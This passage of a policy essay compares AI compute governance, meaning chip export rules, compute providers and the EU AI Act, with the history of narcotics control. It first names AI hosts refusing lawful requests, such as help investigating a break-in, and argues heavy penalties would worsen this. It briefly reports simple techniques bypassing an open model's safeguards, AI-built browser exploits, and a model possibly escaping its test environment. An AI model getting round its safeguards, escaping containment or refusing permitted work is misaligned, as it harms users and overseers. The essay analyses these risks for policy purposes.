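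Customers could also move to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues concede that if one country acts alone, it may lose business and drive the riskiest projects to places with less scrutiny. They suggest an international body modelled on the one that coordinates rules against money laundering, or a club of countries that sells advanced chips only to places with proper oversight. The United States has the leverage to do this as long as foreign data centres depend on its chips, but other governments may resent it. A French government commission complained that the 2023 executive order would reinforce American dominance (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*).

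The biggest gap is developers who own their data centres. When Google trains its own models, no outside supplier can check its identity or cut it off. Close partnerships raise a similar problem, since a provider that has invested in a developer gains from that developer's success. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like any customer's, and add outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for providers. These measures are sensible, but they amount to regulating the developer directly.

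Such an owner could also falsify the chips' self-reported readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's method would need tamper-resistant hardware. The power-cable probes avoid this problem because they belong to the inspector, but somebody would have to install and guard them inside the company's data centre.

### Privacy and legal limits

Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the checking, how they would keep the information secure, and whether the checks would expose trade secrets. They mainly discuss checks built into chips, but the same worries apply to providers. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of the data, that the rules would cover only a few large companies, and that a provider could report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

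This answer works well for billing records but less well for detailed physical signals, which can reveal more than the type of job. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used such signals to recover models' parameters, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of some models. A government could also ask for more data over time. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, notes that governments could make providers disclose data beyond usage and transactions.

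Foreign customers have particular reason to worry that a government will get their data through the provider. In 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft, under its foreign intelligence powers, to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to.

The US government's legal powers were also incomplete when Heim and colleagues wrote. Emergency powers let the president regulate dealings with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency. For domestic customers, the government could demand certain information from industry but had no clear authority to make providers monitor those customers continuously or stop a training run. Heim and colleagues thought that would probably require new legislation.

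Rules that apply across borders can conflict with foreign privacy law. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report on a French customer to the French government, which would then share some information with the US government. That might satisfy the courts, but the United States would learn only what France chose to pass on.

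## Which uses of AI need no controlled supplier?

Anyone with a few expensive desktop computers can run an AI model that is only months behind the best, without approval from a chip exporter or a cloud company. People can also buy a model's answers one at a time, train a small model on a stronger one's answers, or keep using chips they bought years ago. Controlling suppliers does little to prevent any of this on a small scale, but it can still limit how much one user does and may delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

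### Running a downloaded model

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters that anyone can download and many developers can use for free. It uses only 42 billion of them for each token, but the computer must keep them all in memory because different tokens need different ones. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) explains how the model fits on Mac Studios, the company's high-end desktop computers:

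1. At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the model needs more than 1,600 gigabytes of memory.
2. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits cuts this to about 493 gigabytes, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.
3. A Mac Studio has at most 512 gigabytes, which leaves too little room for intermediate results. Two machines can each hold half of the model and pass results along a cable.

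Voorhees (2026) reports in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* that Apple's newest 512-gigabyte machine was due at the end of 2026 and that Apple had not announced its price by mid-October. The 256-gigabyte version with 2 terabytes of storage costs over $11,000, which is too expensive for most households but cheap for a company or a criminal gang.

Apple does not publish a TPP for the M5 Ultra, the chip in this machine, but its tests allow a rough estimate. The previous chip, the M3 Ultra, performs roughly 28 trillion 16-bit operations per second. On work limited by arithmetic speed, the M5 Ultra was up to 4.6 times as fast, which suggests about 130 trillion operations per second and a TPP of around 2,100. That is less than half of the 4,800 at which the strictest chip controls begin.

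Two of these computers have a combined TPP of about 4,100, or 0.03 per cent of the 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access. Even if this estimate were ten times too low, the pair would reach only a third of one per cent. The threshold applies only to data centres, and reaching it would take nearly 6,000 of these machines.

Such a small TPP is enough because answering one person takes little arithmetic. Muse Spark Open needs about 84 billion operations for each token, at two operations per parameter. Four Mac Studios together produced just over 36 tokens per second, which takes about 3 trillion operations per second. Holding the model in memory and reading it quickly is harder, but TPP doesn't measure memory capacity or speed.

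At that speed, four machines running all day could write about 6,200 answers of 500 tokens each, which is plenty for a small business and for many kinds of fraud.

Smaller models need much less memory. In Apple's tests, Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters, took up to 158 gigabytes, and Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion, took up to 68. Each ran on a single previous-generation Mac Studio. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

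### How far behind are the best open-weight models?

Open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of overall ability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a lag of about three months in October 2025, so open models do not seem to be closing the gap on that measure.

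On hacking, the gap between open and closed models seems to be slightly wider but shrinking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Earlier open models were 6 to 10 months behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the newer GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier.

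GLM-5.3 is good enough for many purposes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that it and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made so much money for Anthropic, an American developer of closed models.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent releases of the Firefox web browser. The model analyzed security fixes that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users, and worked out how to exploit the flaws. A victim had only to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. Each attack took about $1,000 of computing, and no compute provider would notice a customer spending that amount, though working backwards from a published fix is probably easier than finding an unknown flaw.

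GLM-5.3's built-in safeguards offered little protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models when their safeguards were on. Anthropic published the paper and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison is not neutral. However, the Firefox tests came from a separate organisation and also suggest that the model is dangerous if misused.

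Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai presented the release as a benefit for defenders, which is partly fair, since Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help.

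### Does a lower cost mean less compute?

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question.

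The amount of computing needed has fallen more slowly than the cost, partly because computing power is getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye's comparison of the two trends implies that the price of computing power falls about 1.5-fold a year. Other causes account for the remaining factor of eight or nine in the fall in cost. These include better algorithms and smaller models, which reduce the computing needed, and lower profit margins, which do not.

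Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that investors may also be paying for part of the price cuts by covering AI companies' losses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower price decline, of five- to tenfold a year. So it would be wrong to conclude that a chip can do 13 times as much useful work each year, though the real improvement still seems large.

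These figures are about running models. Training compute is a separate matter, and Epoch AI's estimates show that developers can now train a good model with much less of it:

| Model | Release | Training operations | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 |

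Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, used just over a quarter of GPT-4's training compute and scored far higher. It came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. Such estimates also normally leave out compute used in failed experiments.

By this estimate, Kimi K2.5 falls below the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The November rule allows 760 H100s without a licence, and these could do this much training in about seven and a half months, so the rule is not a serious obstacle to training a similar model abroad.

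*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways to stay below a training-compute threshold, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can adapt a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or train less and let the model compute more each time it answers. In Ansari's example, a model that would normally need 10<sup>26</sup> training operations might manage with 10<sup>24</sup> if it makes many attempts at each question or reasons for longer. The European threshold, the revoked American reporting rule and Britain's voluntary code place no duties on inference, the computation a model does to produce an answer.

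Using more compute to produce each answer makes every answer more expensive. This approach suits someone who needs a few very good answers, such as the design of one cyberattack, much better than a company with millions of users.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer sends the stronger model many questions through ordinary paid accounts, then trains its own model to give similar answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens and cost about $300,000 at o3's early price of 30 cents per question. Training an existing model further on that much text takes very little computing.

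Chip rules do little to stop someone from training a model on a stronger model's answers, because most of the expensive computing was done earlier, when another company trained the stronger model. Only that company can see the copier's questions, and the copier can make the copying harder to detect by spreading them over many accounts.

The White House and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic 2026) quotes a White House memorandum of April 2026 that describes the resulting models as cheap products that only appear to match the originals on certain benchmarks. Lebovic replies that this was true until recently but is not always true now, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. Even if the White House is right about overall quality, a weaker model can still be good at the one task a criminal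 cares about.

### Buying answers instead of renting chips

Most people who use AI never rent a chip, but instead pay a company that runs the model or use a free service. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price, $1,000 would buy answers to 2.5 million exam questions.

Unlike someone who runs a model at home, these customers depend on a company that could refuse them. A company that hosts a closed model can read their questions, decline to answer and close their accounts, so it is a better-informed gatekeeper than a compute provider. The rules that apply to it are deployment rules.

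A supplier is a weaker gatekeeper when the model is open, because many companies can offer it. At least seven sold access to Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and a customer rejected by one can try another. Ansari points out that know-your-customer checks are also harder for inference than for training. A customer who wants to train a large model signs up for a long job and is easy to identify, whereas inference involves many small requests, often from other programs.

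Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially, so governing inference is more practical than it may sound. But Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings also cover only large commercial providers, not people who run models on their own hardware. Anyone who can retrain an open-weight model can remove its built-in protections.

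### Chips that people already own

Chips that buyers already have, including smuggled ones, become more useful as software improves. If better methods cut the computing needed for some task by a factor of three each year, then after two years 1,000 H100s could do as much of that task as 9,000 could at the start. An old chip's memory limits which models it can hold, but the Mac tests suggest that this isn't a big problem. The older M3 Ultra ran both smaller models, and the newer machine generated text only 1.6 times as fast.

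A buyer cut off from new chips would still fall behind its competitors. This matters a lot to a government competing with another government, but hardly at all to someone writing fraudulent emails.

### Is a copied model like a poppy field?

A copied model is harder to contain than a crop. Poppies need land, seed and a growing season, and officials can see the fields. Even a farmer who escapes notice has to plant again the next year. Someone with a copy of a model can quickly make more, and destroying one copy leaves all the others.

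Home manufacture of drugs is a slightly closer comparison. The secret heroin laboratories of the 1930s escaped the licensing system, as an open-weight model on a private computer escapes export controls. But the laboratories needed new opium for every batch and someone who knew the chemistry, and a careless chemist made bad heroin. A model already downloaded to a computer needs only electricity to run, and every exact copy works as well as the original.

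The first copy of a frontier model is harder to produce than opium. Almost any farmer in a suitable climate can grow poppies, but very few companies can train a model close to the frontier. A government that wants to contain a dangerous model therefore has a fairly good chance before the developer publishes the weights and a very poor one afterwards. Publishing the weights has no equivalent in the drug trade or the treaties that governed it.

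Researchers disagree about what this means for compute governance. Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that efficient open-weight models have already made control through a few large compute suppliers partly obsolete. Gomes, whom Ansari also cites, argues that restricting open-weight models without controlling hardware would only move the risk elsewhere. Both points seem right. A person who already has a model and a computer needs no supplier, but the developers of the next model still need many chips.

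### What still takes a lot of compute

The strongest evidence that scale still matters is how much AI companies spend on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It would be unlikely to spend this much if efficient algorithms had made large amounts of compute unnecessary. Chinese companies have much less compute. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

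Large-scale use takes a lot of compute too. These estimates use the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for 760 H100s, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token:

| Use | H100s needed | Compared with the November threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI agents working at once | About 100 | An eighth |
| 100 million people asking ten questions a day | About 12,000 | 15 times |
| 1 million AI agents working at once | About 100,000 | 130 times |

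Supplier control could prevent a company from serving a whole country or running a million agents. It would not stop a team of a thousand agents, which could still do a lot of damage. Cheaper models also make it possible to run more agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

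Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier companies are cutting the cost of any given level of performance as well as improving their best models. This is a good reason to expect most customers to stay with closed models, where somebody can watch for abuse, but it is much less reassuring about criminals, who choose open models because nobody can refuse them.

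Supplier control can also delay open-weight models. By early 2026, most of the leading ones came from China (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*), so limits on Chinese compute probably slow their development somewhat. It is hard to say how much of the four-to-seven-month gap the controls cause, because American developers also have more money and keep their best methods secret.

A few months' head start can be valuable to defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Fasano and colleagues regard it as similarly capable. Barry's estimate suggests it was still some way behind, which would have given the defenders a little longer.

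Anthropic, not a chip seller or compute provider, created this head start by restricting its own model. Extra time also helps only if people use it. The Firefox attacks worked because Mozilla had published the fixes before users received them, and a longer wait for GLM-5.3 would not have changed that.

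## What can rules on deployment do that rules on suppliers cannot?

Deployment rules can treat a harmful use of AI differently from a harmless one, even when both run on the same chips and the same model. They are weak against people who ignore the law and run models on their own hardware. The European Union's AI Act, the main example of such rules, also largely exempts what a developer does before it releases a model. Supplier control, by contrast, may spread beyond suppliers. Drug control spread from dealers to doctors and users, and some of the harm fell on patients.

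### How American drug control reached doctors

The Harrison Act, which the United States passed in December 1914 partly to carry out the Hague Convention, controlled possession as well as supply from the start. Doctors and pharmacists who handled opium or cocaine had to register with the Treasury, pay a tax and keep records. *The Harrison Anti-Narcotic Law* (Alexander, 1915), written by a federal prosecutor in Georgia, describes the Act as a revenue measure that left the dose to a doctor's honest judgement. The paper also notes that most unregistered people could not possess morphine without a prescription given in good faith.

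The Treasury decided that doctors could not prescribe narcotics to treat addiction, and in 1919 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Webb v. United States*. Webb, a doctor in Memphis, charged 50 cents for each morphine prescription and issued over 4,000 in eleven months. The pharmacist who filled them bought thirty times as much morphine as the average pharmacist with a larger general business. One customer from another state got ten prescriptions at once, each under a different false name.

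The Court had to decide whether an order for enough morphine to keep a habitual user comfortable, with no attempt at a cure, counted as a prescription. The majority thought the answer was so obviously no that it needed no discussion. The ruling therefore covered a careful doctor with one dependent patient as well as Webb, who sold prescriptions by the thousand and whom almost any drug law would try to stop. Four justices dissented, for reasons the Chief Justice had given in a companion case about whether the Act was constitutional.

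According to *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder*, some towns opened dispensaries to supply morphine to addicted residents, but federal prosecutors closed them. *At a Crossroads* says doctors also became reluctant to prescribe opiates even for pain. In 1925 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a doctor accused of giving a known addict one tablet of morphine and three of cocaine, but earlier attitudes to prescribing persisted. American patients can still get methadone for opioid addiction almost only from specially certified programmes, a restriction that *De-implementation of inequitable methadone policy and treatment* traces to this period.

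### Why Britain left the decision to doctors

Britain had accepted the same Convention, and *Professionalization and narcotics* (Berridge, 2009) says its Home Office also wanted a penal policy. But the Home Office needed the medical profession's help to define proper treatment. In the 1920s it turned to a committee of doctors under Sir Humphrey Rolleston, the president of the Royal College of Physicians. The committee included no police officials, according to *Rolleston Report of 1926 (U.K.)* (Johnson).

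The committee concluded in 1926 that addiction was a disease and that some patients might need morphine or heroin indefinitely. According to *A review of the Second Report of the Interdepartmental Committee on Addiction* (Glatt, 1966), a doctor could keep supplying the drug only after making every effort at a cure, and only if the patient would otherwise suffer serious withdrawal symptoms or be unable to lead a fairly normal life. A tribunal would examine doctors whom officials suspected of supplying drugs for other reasons.

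For over thirty years doctors reported fewer than 1,000 addicts a year to the Home Office, and illicit sales were rare. The sociologist E. M. Schur credited the policy, reasoning that people who could get a drug free from a doctor had no reason to buy it from a criminal. But Johnson writes that most observers now believe the system worked because the problem was small.

Later events support Johnson's view. The number of known heroin addicts in Britain rose from 69 in 1960 to 342 in 1964. Glatt's young patients had usually bought their first heroin from people with prescriptions, who exaggerated how much they needed and sold the surplus. Most doctors avoided addicts, so a handful of willing doctors in London supplied many of them. Britain's numbers were still tiny compared with the estimated 60,000 narcotic addicts in the United States. But the British system depended on doctors' judgement,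 so a few careless doctors were enough to let prescribed heroin reach people without prescriptions.

### How possession became an offence

Boister writes in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* that the League of Nations treaties dealt mainly with the legal supply of drugs and left individual users to national governments. The UN's Single Convention of 1961 replaced the 1912 Convention, and a 1988 UN convention dealt with personal use directly.

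| Year | What the treaty required |
|---|---|
| 1912 | Governments should consider making illegal possession an offence |
| 1936 | Governments must punish traffickers severely |
| 1961 | Governments must allow possession only under legal authority, and make intentional breaches punishable |
| 1972 (amendment) | Governments may offer users treatment instead of conviction |
| 1988 | Governments must make possession for personal consumption a criminal offence, if their constitutional principles allow it |

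Supplier control could plausibly lead to punishing users, because once goods circulate outside the licensed trade, a government that wants to keep controlling them can act only against smugglers and users. The order of events doesn't prove this connection. The illicit traffic grew during the 1950s, and governments might have turned to criminal law whatever they had done about factories.

Chip rules have moved a little in this direction. The American rule of November 2026 can require a licence when the owner of a chip abroad finds a new customer for it, and the proposed chip registry would record who owns each controlled chip, but neither makes it an offence for an ordinary person to own a controlled chip.

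### How much of the morphine shortage comes from drug control?

The treaties now do very well at keeping legally made drugs out of the illicit trade. According to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), the International Narcotics Control Board reports that little is diverted and that global stocks of pain medicines are sufficient overall. The Board is assessing a system it supervises, but it also admits that many countries have trouble buying medicines containing morphine.

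Access to medical opioids is extremely unequal. The Institute of Tropical Medicine (2026) reports that more than 95 per cent of the supply, measured in morphine equivalents, goes to high-income countries and only 0.03 per cent to low-income ones. At the current pace, countries with low availability would need about 230 years to reach half the level of high-income countries. A UN research official said in October 2025 that 86 per cent of people live in countries with limited access to pain relief, according to CND Blog's *CND Thematic Discussions on the Implementation of All International Drug Policy Commitments* (2025).

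Drug control can cause shortages in several ways. Under the system of estimates inherited from 1931, a health ministry's estimate of its country's needs sets a legal limit on supply, so an estimate that is too low causes a shortage until the ministry corrects it. The Institute of Tropical Medicine also lists burdensome paperwork and fear of sanctions, problems familiar to American doctors in 1919. IASP (2025), an association of pain specialists, notes that few pharmacies have permission to dispense opioids.

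Researchers disagree somewhat about how important this is. *Towards opioid access without excess* (Rosa, Knaul and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the shortage affects over 50 million seriously ill people in low- and middle-income countries, and attributes it mainly to poor national and global policy. But it also describes a market failure. Generic morphine is so cheap that companies have little reason to make it, and poorer countries often pay more for it because they buy small amounts.

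Other accounts place less of the blame on drug control. PAHO's *People with medical needs are “left behind in pain” reveals new report* says that a World Health Organization survey with respondents from 105 countries found that the barriers vary by place and include money, unreliable supply and mistaken beliefs as well as restrictive laws. The McCabe Centre reports that governments that answered an earlier survey by the Board named lack of training and fear of addiction among the obstacles.

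Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because morphine use differs a lot between countries of similar wealth, according to The News International's *Unequal global distribution of morphine poses obstacle to serious medical needs*. Drug control is probably a substantial cause, but nobody can responsibly estimate its share, because none of these sources divides the shortage among its causes and the causes overlap. For example, a doctor may have had no training with morphine because the hospital has no licence to stock it.

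### Who goes short of compute?

Access to compute is also very unequal, though mostly for other reasons. At the end of 2025, the five biggest American owners and the Chinese companies together owned more than three quarters of the world's AI compute. Everyone else, including all universities and almost every poor country, owned the rest.

Industry led 32 of the 35 most significant advances in machine learning in 2022, according to Bernabei and colleagues. Access to compute is an obvious reason, though higher salaries probably helped. Developing countries have complained to the United Nations that they may be left behind. A UN advisory body proposed "federated access" to compute, and an early draft of a UN agreement on digital technology promised cooperation among developing countries.

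Money is probably the main obstacle. A thousand H100s would have cost $34 million at their release price, excluding the building and electricity. Abolishing export controls would not help a university that can't afford them.

The controls affect some lawful buyers. The November 2026 licence requirement for countries with a high risk of diversion delays a Brazilian hospital group that wants its own chips to analyse scans, even though nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. An American competitor in the same city faces no such delay. The hospital group is still better off than a patient without morphine, because it can rent compute from a data centre in the United States.

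### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It puts duties on "providers", who develop AI or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and on "deployers", who use it in their work rather than for personal purposes. These providers are not the compute providers discussed earlier.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Main duties | Starting date |
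|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Harmful social scoring, or judging workers' emotions from their faces | Nobody may sell or use AI for these purposes | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Choosing job applicants, assessing credit, marking exams | Providers must manage risks and document the system; deployers must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee it and keep logs | August 2026 in the original Act |
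| General-purpose models | Large language models | Providers must document the model and publish a summary of its training data | August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Providers must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | August 2025 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The latest starting dates would be December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal did not postpone the existing bans or the main duties on general-purpose models.

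Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the maximum is generally 7 per cent or €35 million.

Suppose a call centre in Lyon buys software that watches its staff through their webcams and rates how irritated they look. The software might need only one rented chip, so no chip seller or compute provider would have any reason to notice. The AI Act bans this use. But a hospital could use the same software to detect distress in patients who can't speak, because the ban covers only workplaces and education. The Act would class the hospital's use as high-risk and attach duties to it. A rule on chips could not ban the first use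 and allow the second.

Rules on deployment only work if somebody notices a violation. The call centre's staff can see the webcams and complain, but a job applicant may never learn that a program rejected them. The Act also has less influence over a developer with no business in Europe.

The AI Act combines deployment rules with rules for developers, and it uses a training compute threshold to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers similarly risky, so a developer can't avoid those duties simply by training more efficiently.

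### What can the company that hosts a model do?

A developer that hosts its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can scan conversations for misuse. The developer can read what each customer wants, much as a doctor under the Rolleston rules met each patient and decided that patient's case.

The comparison also shows that a host may be too lax because, like Webb, it earns money from every customer. It has no equivalent of the doctor's professional training or of a tribunal that could review its decisions. A host may also be too strict, as when American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

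Heavy penalties would make the second problem worse. If governments fined hosts for every harmful answer, hosts would refuse many lawful requests to protect themselves, much as American doctors stopped prescribing for pain. Penalising careless procedures would be better than penalising each failure, because no filter will catch everything.

### Three cases

Rules on suppliers and rules on deployment apply at different points. The cases below follow particular people to show where each applies. The second and third cases involve the same fraud and differ only in where the model runs.

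| Case | Who could refuse in advance | What governments can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A barred company trains a frontier model | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | Punish the smugglers and restrict sales of the model |
| A fraudster uses a hosted model | The company that hosts it | Prosecute the fraud, with the host's records as evidence |
| A fraudster uses a downloaded model | Nobody, once the weights are public | Prosecute the fraud, if the police can find the culprit |

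Suppose a developer based in China wants to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training on the 760 H100s it can rent abroad without a licence would take over ten years. Supplier control is therefore an obstacle, but smuggling weakens it. With 20,000 smuggled H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, training would take about five months. That is 3 per cent of the number of H100s that Epoch AI thinks had reached China by the end of 2025.

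The AI Act would matter only if the company offered the model in Europe. The Commission could then test it and restrict its sale there. But the American controls are meant to prevent the company from having such a model at all, and rules about its European customers can't do that.

A fraudster might use a hosted model to write 10,000 emails that impersonate a bank, each tailored to the victim. At 500 tokens each, the job takes 5 million tokens. The 760 H100s in the earlier estimate could produce that in 13 seconds, too brief to notice in any record of compute use. The host, however, can see thousands of messages from one account that all pretend to come from a bank. It can refuse the requests, close the account and keep evidence for the police.

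A fraudster can open another account or split the work among several hosts. Requiring hosts to share information about such customers would help, but it would raise the same privacy and competition problems as sharing between compute providers. Ordinary fraud law matters more here than the AI Act, which does not need its own ban on fraud.

Four Mac Studios running a downloaded copy of Muse Spark Open could write the same emails in under two days, with no host to read them and no licence to refuse. A legal ban still applies, and it can deter those with something to lose, such as a company with a reputation, but it deters an anonymous criminal in another country much less.

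Governments can act earlier by regulating the developer. Under the AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce serious risks even if it publishes the weights for free. But the Commission has leverage only before publication, because a later order to withdraw the model from the developer's website would not remove copies that fraudsters had already downloaded. Once a model is public, the best defences may lie outside AI rules, such as banks checking unusual payments and email services blocking impersonation.

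### Could harm happen before a model is released?

A developer can cause harm before it has any customers. Thieves might steal the weights, or a model might escape its test environment and attack other computers. The developer's staff might also use a model for tasks that nobody outside the company has assessed it for.

The AI Act covers this poorly. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Its introductory text also suggests that a model does not count as being on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes, provided the use does not affect people's rights and is not essential to a product for others. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that writes much of a company's code meets these conditions.

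One duty can apply before training ends. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, so the Commission may at least know that the model is coming.

Rules on suppliers could in principle apply earlier than rules on deployment, because a developer needs chips before it has a model. Current American rules don't use this advantage, because they don't cover chips that American developers buy and run in the United States.

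Bernabei and colleagues discuss building checks into the chips. A chip's built-in software could save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, or record whether a training run had passed a threshold, without copying the training data. An inspector could compare these records with what the developer had declared. This would reveal a secret training run, but not whether the finished model was dangerous or what the staff were doing with it.

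Companies might also resist. In 2016 Apple fought the FBI's demand for help opening a suspect's iPhone, and the FBI hired someone else to break in before a court settled the matter. In 2024, Bernabei and colleagues were fairly optimistic that leading AI companies would cooperate, because the companies had made voluntary safety commitments and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for an international agency to verify compute use. But it is easier for a company to support such an agency in general than to let one inspect its own chips.

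The more direct solution is to regulate developers before they release a model, with outside inspectors, security standards and whistleblower protections. These measures are neither supplier rules nor deployment rules in the usual sense.

### Should governments choose one kind of rule?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the main case for supplier control. That case is strongest for possible catastrophes, because supplier control acts before any harm occurs. They propose controlling only very large quantities of chips, which spares most harmless users but also does not cover the fraudster with four desktop computers.

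The European Union regulates AI mainly by use, and the examples of the hospital and the call centre show why that is attractive. Tuch's doubts about the cost of making gatekeepers liable also support this approach. Alexander's argument that open-weight models have made compute controls partly obsolete seems to favour other kinds of rule too. But deployment rules often apply late, and open-weight models weaken them as well. The AI Act's testing duties partly address these problems, but only for developers that want to do business in Europe.

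Bernabei and colleagues want rules on both suppliers and deployment. They argue that governments need some control over data and algorithms as well as compute, and that control over compute can help enforce the other rules. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield would also combine the two, reserving compute controls for the gravest dangers. Gomes warns that restricting open-weight models alone would only move the risk elsewhere, which also supports combining the two kinds of rules.

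This seems the most sensible position, because neither kind of rule handles all three cases. But the Harrison Act suggests a danger in it. The Treasury used the Act, a law for registering and taxing drug sellers, to decide what counted as medicine. Export officials could gradually take on a similar role, and the American exemption for recommender systems already requires them to distinguish between uses of AI. Governments can reduce this risk by leaving judgements about use to regulators who know the field, as Britain left prescribing to doctors.

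A combined system would ideally be international, but setting one up could take too long. Bernabei and colleagues note that eleven years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the start of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries building their own AI industries may also not want to join a system led by the United States. The European Union can regulate its own market without waiting for them, and the United States can restrict its own chips, so a combined system is more likely to develop from separate national rules than from a single treaty.
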